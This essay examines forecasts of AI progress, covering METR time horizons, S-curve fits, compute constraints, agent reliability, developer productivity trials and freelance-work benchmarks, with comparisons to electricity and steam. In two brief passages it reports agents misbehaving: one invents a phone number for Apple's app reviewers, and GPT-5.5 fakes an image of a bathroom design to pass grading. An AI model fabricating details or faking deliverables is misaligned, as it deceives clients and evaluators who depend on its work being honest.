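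METR's own line fits its data much more tightly than that. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) says METR reported an R² of 0.98, meaning that the straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But a random walk with a strong drift also stays close to a straight line in hindsight, so a close fit to past models is weak evidence that forecasts will be accurate. METR's method does not create the exponential shape. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, and they do not dispute the exponential rise.

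### One starting point, three rates

METR's three doubling times show how quickly uncertainty about the slope comes to dominate a forecast. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in mid-March 2026, the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and projects it forward 640 days to mid-December 2027. A working month is 167 hours.

| Doubling time | METR data since | Doublings | Horizon in December 2027 | In 40-hour weeks | Horizon reaches a working month |
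|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | 7.2 | 2,340 h | 58 | January 2027 |
| 131 days | 2023 | 4.9 | 470 h | 12 | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 2019 | 3.3 | 154 h | 4 | January 2028 |

Depending on which of the three growth rates holds, AI's horizon at the end of 2027, meaning the length of software task it has even odds of completing, would be somewhere between four weeks and more than a year of a person's work. The fastest rate gives a horizon 15 times as long as the slowest. The projected dates differ much less, since the three dates on which the horizon reaches a working month all fall within a single year. Forecasters using the same numbers can therefore seem much further apart when they argue about how capable AI will be on a fixed date than when they argue about when it will reach a fixed level.

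The starting point matters less. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, every horizon in the table doubles and every date moves earlier by one doubling time.

Epoch's index gives a rough check on the slope. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. This result favours the middle row of the table, although the two measures share some weaknesses because both depend mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

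All three rates are also faster than METR's first forecast. In 2025 its researchers predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. At the slowest rate in the table, the 50% horizon reaches that length more than two years early.

### What keeps the trend going

Developers improve AI by spending money on computing power ("compute"), data, experiments and researchers. Moore's law ignores this effort and predicts progress from time alone, while Wright's law includes some of it through production. The history of other technologies cannot show which law is the better guide when the effort changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts are usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect if production and time have mostly risen together.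 The difference could matter soon for AI, because some of its inputs have been growing too fast for that growth to last long.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Research it published the same year found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the two trends together multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year.

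Suppose the horizon doubles each time effective compute grows by some fixed factor, and the current doubling time is 131 days. If algorithms kept improving as before but compute grew only twofold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to about 183 days. If compute stopped growing, it would lengthen to about 306 days. The slowdown would probably be greater in practice, since researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Still, a shortage of compute would be more likely to slow the horizon's growth than to stop it.

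Epoch concluded in a 2024 study of the physical limits that fourfold growth could continue until 2030. The tightest constraints were electrical power and chip production, and chip production depended on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the capacity to package chips. Money is also a limit, because no company can triple its spending every year for long. At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion on a computing cluster would be spending $810 billion four years later. Cheaper chips can delay that point.

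The philosopher Toby Ord thinks part of the recent pace of AI progress came from a gain that companies can make only once. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) examines reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason. Companies started with so little of it that they could multiply the amount many times at modest cost. Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much of this training to match the improvement from letting a model reason for 100 times as long. Once reinforcement learning costs about as much as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, multiplying it further is expensive and progress should slow.

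In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that partly fit this account. They show its models' log-perplexity after pretraining, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training. But pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and there was a large gain by GPT-6.2. If the figures are right, pretraining became a source of progress again at about the time when Ord expected the newer methods to become costly. Ord suspects that the pattern is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

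In its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR looked directly for obstacles to further progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the work. It was more confident that faster growth in compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, it will last only as long as the extra spending does.

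Other obstacles might appear only when AI moves into new kinds of work. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that progress would slow if models had to run scientific experiments or act in the world to improve, though it reports no such slowdown as of November 2025. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

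People can also slow the trend on purpose. AI companies paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace across the industry. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts that agreements between companies or governments to limit progress would lengthen his short timelines. With a doubling time of 131 days, a month's halt by every developer would leave later horizons only about 15% lower than without a halt, but a year's halt would leave them at about a seventh of their no-halt level. We can't predict from past capability whether governments will impose such a halt.

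### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends, and many follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. Narayanan and Kapoor's June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths* is subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." Few people on the trajectory side would deny that scaling will run out, but there is disagreement about whether anyone can tell when.

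On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling L the quantity h has already reached:

growth rate = r(1 − h/L)

When h is a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, so a doubling time of 120 days has lengthened to 133. METR's estimates of the doubling time vary by more than that depending on the year the trend line begins. The next table compares three hypothetical horizons that start at one hour and at first double every four months.

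| Time since start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 h | Ceiling of 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 h | 7.9 h | 7.5 h |
| 2 years | 64 h | 60 h | 39 h |
| 3 years | 512 h | 339 h | 84 h |
| 4 years | 4,096 h | 804 h | 98 h |

After a year, the curves differ by 7% at most. The top of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the bottom, so a measurement of that kind is too imprecise to distinguish them. Even after two years, the curve with the lowest ceiling would be hard to distinguish from the others using one model's result, and by the time the difference is unmistakable, that curve has almost finished rising. The same data would also fit a ceiling of 10,000 hours or a million, so a forecaster who sees a smooth exponential has little evidence of where it ends and can't be confident, from that data, that growth will continue for many years or that it is about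 to stop.

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, measured on METR's original task suite. The latest of these models was released in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow in absolute terms, at 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison makes the S-curve look better than it should, as Ge and colleagues largely acknowledge. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They also fitted it to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits its line to their logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, those on the newest models far outweigh the rest. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of four minutes would fit only slightly worse by this measure, even though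 it would miss the whole early trend.

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so the date of the inflection point also implies a ceiling. On the original suite, the horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. An inflection point between those releases puts the ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point with a chart that shows the next model released after the analysis far above the fitted curve.

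Their second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for the slowdown. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one bends, and then levels off. In their fit, the base-model curve bends in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

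Aircraft speed records followed this pattern. Alexander describes how propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved until they reached their limits and a better technology took over. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because no one had enough reason to pay for a successor.

No such flattening had appeared by November 2026, when METR's update with longer tasks found that some capabilities were still rising exponentially. Ge and colleagues could reply that a new S-curve has begun, and OpenAI's pretraining figures might be an example. But then their model would no longer predict a plateau, only that progress will continue as long as researchers keep finding new sources of it, and most people on either side would agree with that. Their February paper calls the plateau a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, but a version for ICML, a leading machine-learning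 conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Scores on every benchmark level off as they approach the maximum, so an S-curve in them is not evidence of a ceiling on capability. This applies to the S-curve that *Large language models are not improving exponentially* finds in results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Alexander proposes a default for people who do not trust any detailed model of AI progress. If they know only how long a process has lasted, their median guess should be that it will last that long again. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before he wrote. Under a standard assumption about how such durations vary, the chance that the trend ends within two more years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%.

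This rule gives too definite an answer. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began in 2024, it is about three years old, and the same formula gives a 40% chance that it ends within two years. The rule also assumes ignorance, but people know a good deal about power supplies, chip factories and budgets. One useful lesson from the rule is that anyone who expects the trend to stop by a certain date should name the cause. Alexander's examples of forecasts that named no cause include the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would level off, and the official energy outlooks that kept predicting an end to the growth of solar power.

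### How earlier forecasts turned out

People tend to forget how badly they misjudged exponential growth, so the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that they write down their predictions and compare them with what happens. Forecasters have done this for AI in enough detail to show both overestimates and underestimates.

Experts have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

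Close observers also underestimated AI progress in 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The low end of that range would make Greenblatt's forecast nearly right. METR's estimate also covers only one company.

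Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have also erred in the other direction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median dates for AGI moved later after years of moving earlier. This shift shows that forecasters lost confidence in their previous forecasts, but we can't know which dates are right until AGI arrives.

*AI 2027* is the most closely graded scenario, and its timeline was ahead of actual progress from the start. In August 2025 the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's results for GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another user replied that the fastest curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year, and called the gap strong evidence against it. A third pointed out that AI in the scenario scored 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by the end of that month, while the best actual score was about 75%.

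They were right about 2025. But Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so AI reached the level that had looked implausible, and did so only a few months later than forecast. When a quantity doubles every few months, a forecast can be too high by a factor of eight and still be less than a year early.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast. At that rate, an event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in about May 2028. In August 2026, the group estimated the pace at 70–90% of the forecast, which would put the same event between June 2027 and February 2028.

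Results for the individual predictions varied widely around the average. By the spring, AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. On how much AI speeds up AI research, the group's figure was only 17%, but this does not mean that progress was about a sixth as fast as forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025, when the scenario begins. Kokotajlo explained that it had since grown at about the rate they expected, but from that lower starting level. By November, Mowshowitz read METR's estimate for Anthropic as several months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. The speed-up is hard to observe, and the group graded its own work, so the single percentages are less informative than the individual predictions.

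Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on the export of AI chips. It was less accurate about AI's effect on public life. Kokotajlo expected AI-driven propaganda to be powerful by now, and has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared. He could extrapolate the technical forecasts from trends in computing power and model size, but he had no comparable trend for the effect of propaganda, which also depended on how people would respond.

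## What test scores leave out of real work

A trend line forecasts only the quantity it plots. If success on METR's tasks has little to do with success in a job, METR's time horizon could keep doubling for years while AI remained unable to do most of the work employers pay for. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving exam, for example, is a valid test of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor test of whether they can drive.

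*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons why benchmark scores can overstate what AI can do. First, AI companies can train on any task that is precise enough for a program to grade. Reinforcement learning now uses tasks that look much like benchmarks, so a model can do well on questions it has never seen because it trained on similar ones. Second, real work comes with vague instructions and unpredictable surroundings, which a test can only approximate.

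Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. An agent that is able to do a job may fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human, or because it has sent too many requests. Budgets also limit what benchmarks can test. When Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, the experiment cost about $20,000, too much to repeat across hundreds of tasks. Scores with poor construct validity are therefore less reliable, but they could be too high or too low. Someone who thinks the trend exaggerates progress needs measurements of real work to show it.

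### Small errors in long jobs

Reliability is how consistently a system performs a task that it is able to perform, including how badly it fails when it fails. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single uncaught mistake ruins the result. The agent finishes the job correctly only if all 100 steps go right, and the chance of that is

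0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So it fails almost two times in three. The table extends the calculation to other error rates and lengths.

| Success rate per step | 10-step job | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Both sides can use these numbers. An agent that passes 90% of ten-step tests may be useless for a job a hundred times as long. But each tenfold cut in the error rate lets an agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. A gain from 99% to 99.9% success per step, which looks small on a short test, would therefore multiply the agent's time horizon by ten. Correcting mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps, or a colleague checking its work, repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its success rate on the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%.

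Actual agents don't follow this model closely. If they did, the tasks they complete 80% of the time would be about a third as long as the tasks they complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 they were less than a tenth as long, probably because its failures depended more on the kind of task than on the number of steps.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers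 had found errors in them.

| Part of reliability | How Rabanser and colleagues measured it | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical attempts at each task | Little; agents often fail on a repeat of a task they have solved |
| Robustness | Rephrased instructions, altered data formats, and tools that failed with a probability of 20% | Most models cope with faults and new formats; rephrasing still causes failures, with modest gains in the latest models |
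| Predictability | Agents rated their own confidence after each task | Confidence matches the average success rate better, but on GAIA agents are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | An AI judge looked for broken rules in the customer-service tasks | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

The overall reliability score averages the first three parts and leaves out safety, because an average would hide disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the newer models were substantially more accurate.

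Part of this lag could come from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it four times in five, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36. This is a reasonable way to separate consistency from accuracy, but users can get correct results more often even when consistency stays flat.

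How much the remaining inconsistency matters depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five independent tries, but has a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. A programmer who reviews the output can discard the bad attempts, and Rabanser and colleagues think such review allowed coding assistants to spread despite imperfect reliability. When a customer-service agent issues refunds on its own, no one catches its mistakes before they take effect.

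### Programmers with and without AI

A more direct way to find out whether AI helps with real work is to let people use it for some of their tasks and not for others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers who took part worked on mature open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with them. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

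Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

These results are compatible with METR's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of an hour. The time horizon compares a model with newcomers to a project, whereas the developers in the trial already knew their code well and had to meet their projects' standards. A model can outperform a newcomer on an isolated task and still slow down an expert who has to explain the project to it and correct its output.

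The trial is also a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how useful AI is. The developers' estimates were off by about 39 percentage points, and even after doing the work they had the direction of the effect wrong.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February in a post on changes to the experiment, and warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

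METR's study ran into difficulty because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably a lower bound. Working time had also become harder to measure, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

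Developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value it, but the 2025 trial had already shown that people can value a tool that slows them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates some of the missing effect by allowing for differences between tasks and between developers. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high, it finds a speed-up of about 20%, compared with an overall estimate of 6% from METR's data. Even 20% is small next to the roughly fivefold rise in the 50% time horizon during 2025.

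METR is considering several new experiment designs, including shorter and better-paid ones. It could also assign every developer the same tasks, which would stop developers from holding back tasks they want to do with AI. But the researchers would then choose the work, as they do in a benchmark.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

Two tests published in October 2025 aimed to be closer to paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. They include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The agent's automation rate is the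 share of projects on which it passes.

Manus, the best agent at launch, automated six projects, a rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found that about 46% of the AI deliverables they examined were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and data visualisation.

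OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave a very different impression. It used tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and experts compare an AI's output with a professional's. In October 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals' quality, and scores had been rising roughly in a straight line. By February 2026, experts rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work as good as or better than the professional's on 74% of tasks.

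Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, put the best Remote Labor Index score that same month at 4%. Someone could have cited one benchmark of real economic tasks to show that AI could do most office work, and another to show that it could do almost no remote work. The scores differ largely because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mostly require research and writing and take about seven hours on average. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of multimedia projects that take 29 hours on average, and models handle images, video and 3D software less well than text.

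Both tests also omit much of what makes jobs difficult. The agent receives all the information it needs, works alone and delivers once. It never has to find out what a client really wants or respond to feedback, and the index excludes projects that depend on talking to a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham therefore think top marks on these tests would not mean AI could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more on planning, delegating and checking.

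Snorkel AI's more recent *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* falls between the two. It sets agents 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The leading agent completed 45.9% of them and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%. This version has only one set of results, so it can't show a trend.

The way people grade such tests can also change the apparent trend. The team behind the Remote Labor Index built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models that had averaged 3.3% with human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it overstated the improvement. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate was nearly six times the older models' average according to the judge,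 and two and a half times according to people. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and an evaluator could discover the fake only by opening the 3D model.

People often report GDPval results through GDPval-AA, a version in which an AI model judges the work. Its scores compare models with one another, not with professionals. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5 on GDPval-AA. That is evidence of continued progress, but it doesn't show how close either model is to a human expert.

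Time horizons are hard to apply outside software because the length of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI across remote work in general. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety also found that AI's success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music that a skilled professional can write down quickly.

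### Trying agents on real jobs

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting with live websites and users. The researchers may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Afterwards they study the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

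In April 2026 they launched CRUX, a project to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was the easy part. The agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app. Almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

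The researchers read the logs and found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, an important detail that a pass mark would have left out.

A claim Google made in May showed why such evaluations need common standards. At its developer conference, Google launched the model Gemini 3.5 Flash and a new version of Antigravity, its agent app. It said that a few dozen agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined how much this proved in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not disclose how many attempts it had taken to write. Google also said that the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but it did not define what would count as an intervention or make clear whether anyone had restarted agents by hand.

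Students often build simple operating systems as coursework, so there are many examples online. Google acknowledged that its agents might have reproduced existing code but reported no check for copying. Even without direct copying, patterns from the training data might have made this task easier than writing a new kind of program. Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so no one outside the company could investigate. The critics did credit Google for publishing the exact cost and the amount of text the agents had processed.

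They also conceded that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help, without getting stuck or confused. This is an important concession from the normal-technology side. If every uncaught error were fatal, a run of many thousands of steps would almost certainly fail, even with a 99.9% success rate per step. Agents that keep making progress must be repairing many of their own mistakes, or making mistakes that do not ruin the result.

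Open-world evaluations can't supply a trend to replace METR's. They are hard to reproduce, and two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different models do. A single success shows that an agent can do something under favourable conditions, but not how often it will. But Kapoor and colleagues value these evaluations as early warnings, because something an agent can do once with expert help may soon be common. After publishing their own app, they advised app stores to prepare for agents that submit spam on a large scale. Here, defenders of the normal-technology view apply the trajectory view's reasoning to a particular ability.

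### A delay or a lasting gap

People who forecast from capability trends can accept that AI's test scores overstate its usefulness. They reply that its performance on real work is also improving, so the gap may delay the effects they predict but not prevent them. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, described the latest Remote Labor Index results as a significant improvement in AI's ability to automate freelance projects.

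| Date | Best agent's model or product | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Early reports, including those from Import AI and The Decoder, gave the last figure as 16.1%. A rise from six projects to 38 is far too large to be chance, but the test conditions also improved. The original agents had an hour for each project and little suitable software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work until they improved it.

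Better conditions can't explain the whole rise. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had the same software and time limit, and Fable 5 succeeded on almost twice as many projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but the Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text.

The odds of success rose about sevenfold in eight months. At that pace, the best agent would match the freelancers on half the projects in early 2027. If better conditions accounted for half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, that point would come in late summer 2027. Three measurements taken under changing conditions are a weak basis for predicting a date, but they do show that performance on paid work has risen along with test scores.

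METR's trials provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The first group of developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, but those who returned later that year appeared to work faster with it. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the later trial lost the most enthusiastic AI users, so it probably understated how much AI helped. GDPval scores have also risen.

The reply that usefulness simply follows capability after a delay is weakest on reliability. If it were right, we would expect two years of large gains in accuracy to have made agents clearly more consistent by now. Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in consistency, although the agents' calibration and compliance with rules had improved noticeably. They think AI companies may have trained deliberately for the qualities that improved. If so, consistency might improve quickly once companies train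 for it.

Until then, how long the delay lasts should depend on how easily someone can check the result. Software tests can expose many bad attempts within minutes, so an inconsistent agent can still save a programmer time. Checking a building design or a legal opinion may take an expert almost as long as producing it. For that work, a higher success rate is much less useful until the agent can also identify its wrong answers.

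## The comparison with steam, electricity and computers

Even an AI system that does paid work well changes the economy only as firms rearrange their work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, largely because firms took that long to adapt to steam power, electricity and computers. Their forecast depends on the judgements that AI belongs in the same class as those technologies and that whatever slowed them will slow AI too.

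### What makes a technology general-purpose

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described the three features of a general-purpose technology: it is widely used, it keeps improving, and its users make further inventions. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) quotes their example of the electric motor, which cut manufacturers' energy bills and also let them design better factories. Much of the gain therefore depends on what users invent.

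AI keeps improving on the capability measures. It is also spreading, since one language model can draft a contract, correct a program and answer a customer, although many sectors still use it lightly. Of the three marks of a general-purpose technology, its effect on invention is the least settled and possibly the most important. Software firms already build products on models they did not make, and the IMF (2025) describes AI as a new method of invention as well as a likely general-purpose technology. Trajtenberg (2017), in *AI as the next GPT*, classed AI as a general-purpose technology five years before ChatGPT. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, more cautiously says it is beginning to emerge as one.

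Classing AI as a general-purpose technology is a weak basis for a forecast, though. Economists' lists of such technologies include the waterwheel, the laser and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The definition doesn't specify how fast a general-purpose technology spreads or how large its effects are, so forecasters turn to particular cases, above all electricity.

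### Electricity in the factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, which generate electric current.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. The table shows what followed in American manufacturing. Each share is that year's motor capacity from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* divided by the total drive capacity from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The productivity figures also come from Devine.

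| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the motors' share doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade it rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for 40 years, recovered by half.

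The reason lies in how factories used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the flow of materials. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. The first manufacturers to go electric replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 where one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. In the early 1890s, steam was usually still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power.

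Manufacturers next divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This "group drive" wasted less power, but owners often just added the motors to the equipment they already had. The large gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor for each machine. Because wires could run anywhere, firms no longer needed the overhead shafts or the heavy walls that had supported them. They built lighter, single-storey factories and placed the machines in the order in which materials passed through them. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

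David and Wright find that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, up from 0.2% a year in the previous decade. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so the cause must have been something they had in common.

Electrification was one such cause, and owners had delayed it because it did not pay to scrap a steam-age plant that still worked. But David and Wright consider a purely technological explanation inadequate. The United States had also ended mass immigration from Europe. Real industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. Wartime conditions may also have held back investment that firms then made all at once. The dates in the table therefore reflect more than the time it takes to reorganise a factory.

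### Steam and computers

Steam took longer still. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to British productivity growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock and supplied no more power than water did. Steam contributed very little to growth before 1830, and its contribution, including railways, peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity.

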